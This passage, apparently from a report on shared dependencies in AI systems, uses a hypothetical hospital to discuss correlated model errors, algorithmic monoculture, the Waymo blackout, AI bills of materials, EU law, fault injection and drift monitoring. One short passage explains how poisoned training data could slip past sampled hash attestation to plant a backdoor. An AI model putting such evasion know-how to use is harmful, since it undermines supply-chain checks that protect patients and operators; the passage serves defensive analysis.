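With *r* at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with one another.

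In the test closest to the hospital's problem, *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real patient cases to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and on one hip image all seven missed the same second fracture. But the doctors had picked cases they expected the systems to fail, and each system failed about 79% of them. At that rate, all seven would have failed about six of the same cases even if their failures were independent. Pairs of systems reached the same verdict in 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% under independence, which implies a correlation of about 0.23. With that correlation, two checks that each miss 1% of cases would still miss the same case 24 times as often as independent checks would, though a correlation measured on such hard cases may not hold for routine ones.

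*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports fewer shared errors. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. On one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. The maths result is hard to reconcile with Chen's 5.2%, since adding models to a group cannot increase the number of questions that all of them get wrong. The difference probably comes from the questions, the grading or the definition of a shared error, so neither figure is a reliable guide to another task.

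### One model for many institutions

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same or similar models by many institutions for the same kind of decision. For example, a patient whom a model misjudges at one hospital cannot get an independent second opinion at another hospital that uses the same model. Critics of monoculture worry most about people whom the shared model wrongly rejects, because they are rejected everywhere. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen job applications.

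Kleinberg and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a more accurate shared model can make decisions worse overall. As a simplified example, suppose that recruiters at two firms each overlook an excellent applicant 15% of the time, independently of each other, so both overlook her 2.25% of the time. A commercial screening model would overlook her only 10% of the time, so each firm makes fewer mistakes by buying it. But if both firms use it, both overlook her 10% of the time. Neither firm gains by going back to its recruiters, because its own miss rate would rise to 15%.

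The shared model is better for her if it overlooks her less than 2.25% of the time, or if the recruiters already make mostly the same mistakes. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, both overlook her with probability 2.25% + 12.75% × *r*, which is more than 10% once *r* exceeds 0.61. Replacing one shared language model with several that make similar errors therefore helps less than the example suggests.

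Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of these applicants were unsuited to the job, so the figures overstate the injustice.

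In a second simulation, firms made offers until they had filled their posts. A single shared model was best for the average applicant who found a job, because successful applicants received more offers and could choose the firm they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under a shared model, but raised them sevenfold when firms ranked at random. Firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest models from several companies, because those models' accuracy outweighed their correlated errors.

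A shared model does not necessarily reduce the number of people hired, but it can concentrate the refusals on the same people. This concentration matters more for loans or medical care, which many qualified people need, than for a job that only a few people can do. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rightly warns against condemning monoculture by a quick analogy with farming.

### The San Francisco power cut

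Many units can also fail at once because of something outside them, even if each one works as designed. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that was unsure could ask a remote worker for confirmation.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller.

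City officials later cited Waymo data listing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's December account includes none of these numbers. In January, a company representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi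 numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. A team this small can support a large fleet on an ordinary day because cars run into difficulty at different times, but the power cut put all of them in difficulty at once. If each request took an assistant one minute, the team could answer 4,200 an hour. If 800 cars each asked for help every 20 minutes, the team would receive 2,400 requests an hour and could keep up. If they asked every ten minutes, it would receive 4,800, and the queue would grow by 600 an hour. The power cut also overloaded Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, where one city employee waited 53 minutes.

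Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since arranged to send instructions to the whole fleet during a large outage, so cars don't have to request help at each dark signal. This should prevent the same backlog, but it creates a new common cause of failure, because a wrong instruction would reach every car.

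### Whether a different supplier helps

Buying the second model from another company, the obvious remedy, has only a small measured benefit. On a mixed set of tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. With one method of reading the judgements from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose slightly. These readings were wrong about a fifth of the time, so many errors would have coincided by chance. For two models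 that each miss 1% of cases, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses by about a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%. That reduction is useful, but the remaining rate is still 27 times the 0.01% expected if the models' errors were independent.

Models sold under different brand names can also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. Such close agreement doesn't prove that the models share weights, but the pair would be a poor choice for a buyer who wants independent checks. Models with different weights may still have learned from the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, whereas the effect of sharing a pretrained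 model depended on how developers adapted it.

Even two unrelated models can depend on the same things at the hospital:

| Shared part | How it defeats both models | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' notes | Both read the same wrong entry | A check against the bedside monitor |
| Gateway | An intruder changes both requests | A separate connection for the reviewer |
| Software library | The same bug removes text from both requests | Separate code for each model |
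| Cloud data centre | One outage stops both | A second site, or staff who read the notes themselves |

A buyer can measure how differently two models behave instead of trusting brand names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and compressed them, first separately and then in pairs. Two answers share a lot of structure if they take up much less space when compressed together. The researchers corrected for length and character frequency. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, but the improvement is modest.

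How the hospital combines the models' answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in a test of Colombian law, less than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the hospital instead calls a person whenever two models disagree, a correct model can prompt a review even when it would lose a vote. But in the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

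A simpler, different kind of check may protect patients better than a second language model. The hospital could write a short program that checks whether every abnormal reading in the notes appears in the summary. Suppose the program misses 10% of danger signs, ten times as many as the reviewing model, but independently of the first model. Together, the first model and the program would miss 0.1% of danger signs, a third of the 0.31% that two language models with a correlation of 0.3 would miss. The program would be the better choice as long as it missed less than about 31% of danger signs. It would not be perfectly independent, since an unusual abbreviation could confuse both it and the language model. But it could run on the hospital's own computers without the gateway, and it would not add another supplier whose updates need monitoring.

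## Listing the components of an AI system

The hypothetical hospital can pin, test or replace a component only if someone knows it is there. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) also lists the models and datasets and their origins.

People who argue for such lists usually point to Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common logging library. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the flawed library as a hidden dependency. People had to find out whether their software had the flaw before they could fix it.

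### What an SBOM records

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the general guidance on 29 July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* specifies 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash, the method for computing the hash, and its relation to other components. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool.

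The previous version, from 2021, called for only the components that a program uses directly. The new one also calls for the components of those components, at every level. If a value is missing, whoever compiles the list has to say whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

These fields suit ordinary software better than AI. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, so the hospital could follow the guidance without mentioning its training data. CISA adds no fields for AI and instead refers readers to guidance that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published in May.

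### The G7 list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (2026) lists 50 elements in seven clusters and is meant to supplement the general SBOM fields.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list's author, date, version, signature and tools | The IT department made the list on 1 December |
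| System-level properties | 9 | The system's parts, the flow of data between them, and the intended use | Test results arrive from the outside laboratory |
| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, version, hash, licence, training, limitations and ancestors | The small model from the public hub |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's source, content, sensitivity, statistics and licence | The old patient records used for training |
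| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system | The open-source libraries |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certificates and links to known vulnerabilities | Access controls on the nurses' notes |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | The share of time the system is available |

Nine of the ten metadata elements also appear in CISA's list. CISA defines the tenth, the dependency relationship, as one component needing another to operate, while the G7 version also covers a component "largely derived from" another. A fine-tuned model can run without the original, so CISA's definition would not clearly cover the link between them.

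The system-level cluster is the most useful for the hospital's data feeds. It covers the source and destination of each data flow, including outside services, so a complete entry would show that the warning model uses the laboratory's results. But no element covers the laboratory's analyser or units, and none would record that the order feature depends on the doctors' habits.

The dataset cluster covers where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and how they made any synthetic data. It also includes a suggestion to record statistics such as the mean and variance. If the hospital had recorded the mean result of the blood test that read 10% high, its staff could have compared that mean with the new readings after the laboratory corrected the test.

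The performance cluster covers properties such as resistance to manipulation, uptime and speed, but not the model's accuracy. The working group also considered an element for how much a system decides by itself, which would help to judge the damage from a break-in, but left it out for now.

#### An entry for the hospital's small model

A shortened entry for the pretrained model might look like this:

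```
{
  "model name": "ward-notes-small",
  "model version": "1.2",
  "model producer": "notes-lab (hub user name)",
  "model hash algorithm": "SHA-256",
  "model hash value": "9f3c71d2...",
  "model license": "Apache-2.0",
  "derived from": "unknown",
  "training data": "unknown",
  "known limitations": "unknown"
}
```

In practice, a program would write the entry in one of the two common formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. The hospital's staff computed the hash themselves, so they can check at any time whether the file on the server is still the one they downloaded. They copied the name, producer and licence from the hub's page and have no evidence for them beyond the uploader's claims. They know nothing about the model's ancestor, training data or limitations, which would be the most useful information for judging how it might behave.

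The entry for the hosted model that summarises the notes would be even shorter. The provider keeps the weights, so the hospital would also have to write "unknown" for the hash. CISA also warns that online services change so often that a new list for every version could overwhelm both the provider and the customer.

### How complete the lists are for public models

Erfan and colleagues generated AIBOMs for the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, which collects whatever it can find on a model's page and gives the resulting list a score out of 100. The tool sorts the fields into five categories, each with a fixed weight:

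category score = (fields present / fields in the category) × weight

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

A *model card* describes a model's purpose, training and limitations. The only required fields are those that make the file a valid CycloneDX document, such as its format and serial number, and the tool fills them in automatically.

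The points add up to 57.0. The tool then subtracts 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are missing. It subtracts another 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing. The mean final score was 54.31, or about 95% of 57.0, so nearly all the lists seem to have lost the 5%. Scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7.

The lists included a licence for 73% of the models, a named dataset for 38,542 (39%), technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. They included limitations for 49% of the models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of those with neither.

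#### What the score leaves out

The score counts filled fields, whether or not their contents are true or useful. Nearly every list had a model description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 were more than placeholder text. An uploader who filled every model-card field with invented text would raise an average score by 24 points before penalties.

The 269 models with the top score of 68.7 were mostly from well-known model families or were redistributed copies of them, and a large share seem to have been compressed versions. A copy redistributed by an unrelated party can therefore get the same score as a carefully prepared original.

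Some of the results probably reflect the tool more than the models. The metadata score was almost exactly 40% for every model because the tool nearly always filled the same two of the five fields. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 lists. It is hard to believe that no publisher described a model's intended use, since that is one of the main purposes of a model card. More likely, the tool did not recognise the text or had no rule for extracting it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

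For this reason, 54.31 is a poor measure of how well publishers document their models. The 39% figure for datasets is better evidence because that field did vary between models, though the tool may have missed datasets that a page mentioned only in prose.

### Signed and attested records

A list that anyone can edit is weak evidence, so researchers have tried to tie each entry to the component it describes. An *attestation* is a signed statement about a component, for example that a certain program produced a model's weights from a certain dataset.

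*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of signed statements. The developer hashes and signs the training data, the training code, the weights, the settings and the code that runs the finished model. Each statement refers to the ones before it, so a buyer can trace the weights back to the data. If someone replaces the weights after signing, the check fails because the new weights don't match the signed hash. When a flaw is discovered in a training library, people can also use the chain to find every model trained with that library.

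The system is less useful against poisoned data, although Safronov and colleagues list protection against it among the system's uses. A hash shows whether the data changed after the developer signed it, so data that was already poisoned passes every check. The paper compares TAIBOM's features with those of other formats but does not measure how well it detects anything.

Safronov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. "Trusted" in their sense does not mean secure, because the whole chain depends on honest data providers and on the people who hold the signing keys. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw a statement when a component turns out to be compromised. They also suggest signing hashes of only a sample of very large datasets, because these are slow to sign. If the sample covers 1% of the data's storage blocks, an attacker who puts 250 poisoned documents, enough to plant a backdoor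 in earlier experiments, into a single block has a 99% chance of avoiding the sample.

#### Recording what actually runs

A developer's list can also be wrong because the program loads something that nobody declared. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, address this by recording an analysis while it runs. Their framework is meant for secure research environments, where scientists work on confidential data such as patient records. It works in five steps:

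1. Before the analysis starts, list the installed packages.
2. During the run, record which libraries and models the program loads.
3. Record the model's structure, settings and hash.
4. Look up every component in public databases of known vulnerabilities.
5. Hash the results and tie them to the signed list.

In tests on 17 data-analysis workflows, the framework found 181 different vulnerabilities in 6,520 components. About 96% of its matches were correct, and it found 91% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. Most misses came from undocumented dependencies or unclear version numbers. Because the benchmark was two existing scanners, a dependency that none of the tools could detect probably did not count as a miss, so the true share may be lower than 91%. Average staff time per check fell from 110 to 41 minutes.

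Radanliev and colleagues describe their tests as controlled and replay-based, and leave studies of everyday use to future work. The short checking program printed in their paper confirms that each component has a hash, but it does not compare the hash with the model file, and it ignores the signature. A list with invented hashes and no signature would pass, so people can easily overestimate a successful check.

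Even a full check has limits, because a valid signature does not make a list true, just as it did not make the October release of LiteLLM safe. According to CISA, confirming that a list is accurate and complete takes other evidence, such as an analysis of the finished program. The uploader of the hospital's small model could sign a statement that the training data included dialysis patients, and the signature would be valid even if the statement were false.

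### What the law requires

The G7 and CISA elements are not mandatory, and both documents say that they create no new requirements. The binding duties in Europe come from two laws, and most of those duties have not taken effect.

| Duty | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Keep an SBOM | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
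| Document stand-alone high-risk AI systems | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Document high-risk AI in regulated products | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers who sell software or connected devices in the EU. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies (those the product uses directly), but that the law does not prescribe a format.

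The legal minimum is therefore weaker than CISA's guidance. A manufacturer could keep a lawful SBOM that omits a flawed library two levels down, where Log4Shell was often found. SafeDep's *SBOM and the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* quotes the legal definition, which covers components in a product's "software elements", so a manufacturer probably would not have to list training data. The Act also exempts products covered by the EU's medical-device rules, and the hospital's warning model may well be one of them.

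#### The AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the hospital's system counted as high-risk, the company behind a paid component would have to cooperate, but the person who uploaded the small model would probably have no such obligation.

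These duties were due to begin for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

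The delay may matter less than the exemption for older systems. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. That gives manufacturers a reason to leave old, undocumented systems as they are. It is unclear whether updating a hosted model inside such a system would count as a significant design change.

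The postponement does not cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model have had to tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, with some exceptions for open-source models. At the hospital, this information could help with the hosted model, but probably not with the small one.

### Parts lists and behaviour

Critics object that a list of parts does not show how a system will behave. Two of the kidney-injury models described earlier differed only in their random seeds but reacted very differently to altered records. Their bills of materials would be identical except for the hash of the weights. Even a perfect entry for the hospital's small model would not show that it underestimates risk in dialysis patients unless somebody had found the error and recorded it.

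Lists can also fall behind the software they describe. Trent (2026) argues in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that AI coding assistants routinely add code and dependencies that never appear in a software bill of materials (SBOM), just as European law is making SBOMs compulsory. The G7 working group says an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and must be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

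Supporters can accept all of this, because they mainly want the list so that organisations can check whether they are affected when news of a flaw or a malicious release breaks. CISA argues that a recipient should be able to do this from the SBOM alone, and that organisations with SBOMs can respond much faster than those without. If the hospital had listed its components, its staff could have searched the list for LiteLLM 1.107.0 within minutes of the warning instead of inspecting every computer. Suppliers can also publish a statement, in a format called VEX, on whether a flaw in a component can be exploited in their product, so that customers don't rush to fix something harmless.

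A system may contain a component that its list omits. Suppose a hospital group runs 100 systems, ten of which contain a flawed library, and each of those ten systems' lists has a 90% chance of naming it. A search of the lists finds about nine of the ten, and the tenth looks the same as the 90 unaffected systems. This is still far better than having to check all 100 with no lists, and staff could scan the systems that would do the most harm if they failed.

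The same reply is much weaker for models and data at present. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, the hospital could not tell whether its small model was affected, because the entry for the model's ancestor is "unknown". If they found a poisoned dataset, 61% of the Hugging Face lists include no datasets, so a search of them would miss most of the models trained on it, unless those models were unusually well documented. The hospital would have to use lineage tests instead.

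## Testing and monitoring dependencies in use

A list of components helps the hospital search for a known flaw, but it doesn't show how the system behaves when a component changes. To find that out, the staff of the invented hospital carry out an audit. They start at the screen where the alerts appear and ask what supplies it, then what supplies that, until they reach a person, a machine or another organisation. This gives them a *dependency graph*:

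```
monitors, laboratory feed, order record, nurses' notes -> record system
record system (numbers)  -> warning model
record system (notes)    -> gateway -> internet -> hosted model
hosted model             -> small pretrained model -> warning model
open-source libraries    -> small pretrained model, warning model
old patient records      -> warning model (at each retraining)
warning model            -> alert screen -> ward staff
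ward staff               -> order record, old patient records
```

The first list of the hospital's dependencies had six entries, but the graph has 12, not counting the ward staff. All four clinical inputs pass through the record system, so one update to it could disrupt them all. The last line creates a feedback loop, because staff who respond to alerts order more tests and change what happens to the patients.

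For each dependency, the staff then fill in one row of a table.

| Dependency | Who controls it | How it can change | Possible harm | Test that would reveal it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitors | Hospital, manufacturer | Noisier sensors | Sick patients look stable | Add noise to old readings | A nurse measures by hand |
| Laboratory feed | Outside laboratory | Recalibration, repeated results | Missed alerts | Delay, freeze or rescale results | Show "no score" when results are too old |
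| Order record | Doctors | New ordering policy | Scores stop tracking severity | Shuffle the orders | Model without orders |
| Nurses' notes | Nurses | New charting template | Summaries omit symptoms | Rewrite old notes in the new template | Model without notes |
| Record system | Its vendor | Renamed codes | Several inputs vanish together | Rename a code in a copy | Standard vital-signs score on paper |
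| Gateway | Maintainers, hospital IT | Update drops text | Wrong summaries | Replay old notes | Model without notes |
| Internet connection | Network company | Outage or delay | No summaries | Disconnect it | Model without notes |
| Hosted model | Provider | Update under the same name | Summaries miss danger signs | Replay old notes every week | Model without notes |
| Pretrained weights | Uploader on the hub | Replaced file, inherited fault | Low scores for some patients | Check the hash, compare patient groups | Last approved copy |
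| Open-source libraries | Volunteers, companies | New default, malicious release | Altered scores, stolen data | Replay in an isolated copy | Last approved version |
| Old patient records | Hospital | Alerts change outcomes | Retraining removes useful alerts | Run the new model in parallel | Keep the current model |
| Alert screen | Hospital IT | Delayed messages | Nobody comes | Send an invented patient through | Telephone the ward |

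The fallbacks column needs as much scrutiny as the others. Four rows list a model that doesn't use notes, so the hospital has to build that model, keep it up to date and practise switching to it. It also has to expect more false alarms. In the San Diego sepsis system, leaving out the notes raised false alarms per correct alarm from about 0.7 to three, so a night team with time to visit five patients would spend many more of those visits on false alarms.

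A fallback should also not depend on the part that has failed. The paper vital-signs score still works when the record system is down, but the model without notes does not. If there is no good fallback, showing a blank with an explanation is usually safer than showing an old number, because staff can respond to a blank.

### Breaking one input at a time

Engineers call it *fault injection* when they break part of a system on purpose to see what happens. The hospital does this on a copy of its system with old cases, so no patient depends on the result. These are the four basic faults, applied to the laboratory feed:

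| Fault | What the staff do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Remove every result | Whether the screen reports the gap or the program fills in an average |
| Delay | Deliver results six hours late | How far the scores of sick patients fall |
| Freeze | Repeat the last result as if it were new | Whether any check detects the repetition |
| Corrupt | Multiply results by 1.1, change the unit or swap patients | Whether the range checks catch it |

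Corrupting a category can be as damaging as corrupting a number. Yan (2020), in *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning*, describes an online form whose designers change "male" to "Male". The program that prepares the data doesn't recognise the new spelling and converts it to a blank. The model accepts blanks, so it raises no error, but its predictions get worse.

The delay test is very important for models like the hospital's. Noori and colleagues measured how far the risk predicted by BEACON, the intensive-care model in Bern, fell as laboratory results aged. Among patients who soon deteriorated, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient's condition.

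BEACON's developers had looked for this problem before deployment by resampling their test data as if staff measured everyone at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But they had excluded the times when blood pressure or lactate values were missing, which is when old results do the most damage. A fault-injection test that leaves out incomplete records can be falsely reassuring in the same way.

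Some tests change inputs that should not affect the output. The National Academies recommend randomly altering image backgrounds or other irrelevant inputs to find shortcuts the model has learned. For example, if changing a patient's bed number changes the risk score, the model has probably learned to use an irrelevant input.

### Why single faults are not enough

A system with 12 dependencies has 12 that can fail alone and 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs that can fail together. Testing every combination of the four kinds of fault requires 48 single tests and 1,056 tests of pairs. At ten minutes each, the single tests take 8 hours and the tests of pairs take 176 hours.

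Testing features or components one at a time doesn't replace testing them in pairs. In the two-feature model from earlier, shuffling both inputs raised the error by much more than the sum of the increases from shuffling each one alone. The LiteLLM outage of September 2026 happened only because two faults occurred at once.

The hospital can start with the pairs most likely to cause trouble. These are parts that share a supplier or a route, such as the four inputs that pass through the record system, and each part paired with its fallback. For example, if the ward's telephones use the same network as the alert screen, one broken switch could disable both. Testing only these pairs will miss surprising ones, and it leaves the 220 possible combinations of three parts untested.

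### Replaying old cases

After every change to a component, the staff *replay* a fixed set of old cases and compare the new outputs with the old ones. This requires the inputs exactly as the system received them, which the database may no longer contain. Yan gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's bill on admission from the doctor's guess at the length of stay. Somebody later overwrites the guess with the actual length, so a replay from that database would give the model information it never has in real use, and the results would look too good.

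A hosted model can give different answers to the same request, so staff should replay the same requests twice on the current version to learn how much its answers normally vary before they attribute a difference to an update.

#### How many cases

Say that 90% of the hosted model's summaries used to include every danger sign in the notes, and that an update lowers this to 85%. The usual formula for the number of test cases per version is

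*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the test's *power*). The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per version. If a nurse takes two minutes to grade a summary, grading one version takes about 23 hours. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 cases per version, so a team that checks 50 summaries after an update can reliably detect only a very large fall.

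The formula assumes that each version gets different cases. A replay gives both versions the same cases, which removes much of the chance variation. If the update spoils 7% of the summaries and repairs 2%, accuracy falls by the same five points, but about 280 shared cases are enough to detect the drop. A replay doesn't reduce the number of cases needed if the two versions make unrelated mistakes.

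#### Results by site and patient group

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments accounted for only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error barely affected the overall figures. *TRIAGE*, a set of recommendations for evaluating clinical AI, also warns that stable overall results can conceal drift within vulnerable groups.

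Small groups also make the comparison less reliable. If the hospital divides 680 cases per version equally among five wards, it has only about a 24% chance of noticing a five-point fall on any one ward. Testing all five at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. In Bern, the gap in BEACON's accuracy between men and women briefly crossed a warning threshold, but Noori and colleagues attribute the spike mainly to small numbers of patients. The hospital should choose the most important groups in advance and collect extra cases for them.

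### Running a new version in parallel

Old cases don't include this month's patients or equipment. Before a new version influences any decisions, the hospital can run it on live data alongside the current one, without showing its predictions to anyone on the ward. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* calls this a *silent trial*. The trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts.

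If two patients deteriorate each day, collecting 280 such patients takes 140 days. The staff can learn something sooner by reading the records of patients whom the two versions score very differently. A silent trial also can't reveal problems that arise from how nurses and doctors respond to the new alerts, so the hospital might switch one ward first and keep the old version ready.

### What drift alarms miss

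Replays and silent trials check a system at chosen times, while a *drift alarm* continuously compares recent inputs with older ones. It doesn't use outcome data, so it is useful when outcomes take weeks to arrive.

Some changes are easy to catch this way. When the laboratory corrected the blood test that had been reading 10% high, the average result fell from 88 to 80. If the hospital had a record of the old average and spread, it would need fewer than 60 new results to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

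But a model's accuracy depends on how the inputs relate to the outcome, and the alarm monitors only the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that monitoring inputs gives no signal when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. If a new drug halved the death rate among patients with certain readings on admission, those readings could look the same as before while the model's predictions became far too high.

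The hospital can sometimes catch a change by monitoring columns together. When doctors began ordering tests on a rota, the correlation between the order record and the oxygen reading fell from 0.73 to zero, but separate alarms on each column would not have gone off.

Alarms can also miss harmful changes when there is too little data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, tested several detectors on photographs that differed subtly from the training pictures and that image classifiers handled less well. With 50 photographs, five common detectors raised the alarm in 4% to 12% of trials. The researchers had set the tests to allow false alarms 10% of the time, so these detectors did no better than chance. On tissue slides from another hospital, the same five detected the change in 23% to 89% of trials.

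Whether staff detect a shift can also depend on the length of the period they examine. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift in their Toronto data when they compared the pandemic with earlier years, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, using a 14-day moving window.

### Alarms without harm

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five detectors for 30 simulated days on data in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, which is common in banking, sorts each feature into bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the share in the reference data. With 50 records a day, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it did so on 1.6 days on average.

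Random variation explains much of this. With ten bins, the index averages about 9 divided by the number of records from chance alone, which is 0.18 for 50 records. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2, and the data had 14 features, so on any given day at least one was likely to exceed it.

Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, gave very few false alarms but missed nearly all the real changes that Singh introduced. Singh writes that a stricter threshold, meant to account for repeated testing, substantially reduced false alarms. The detailed results don't support this, because the counts were identical with and without the stricter threshold.

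An alarm can be correct even when no one is at risk. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on chest X-rays, distinguishes changes that a test can detect, changes that affect information the model uses, and changes that make its results worse. For example, a new image format could alter every file without affecting any diagnosis. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that a high drift score was a "sensitive but not specific" sign of a change in performance. Performance became less stable when the score was high, but it improved for some conditions.

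Retraining automatically after every drift alarm is risky. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that keep learning from a stream of data. In 12 of 29 set-ups, error tended to be higher when there were more correct alarms, and in two it tended to be lower. These are only correlations, and they depended noticeably on how the researchers defined a correct alarm.

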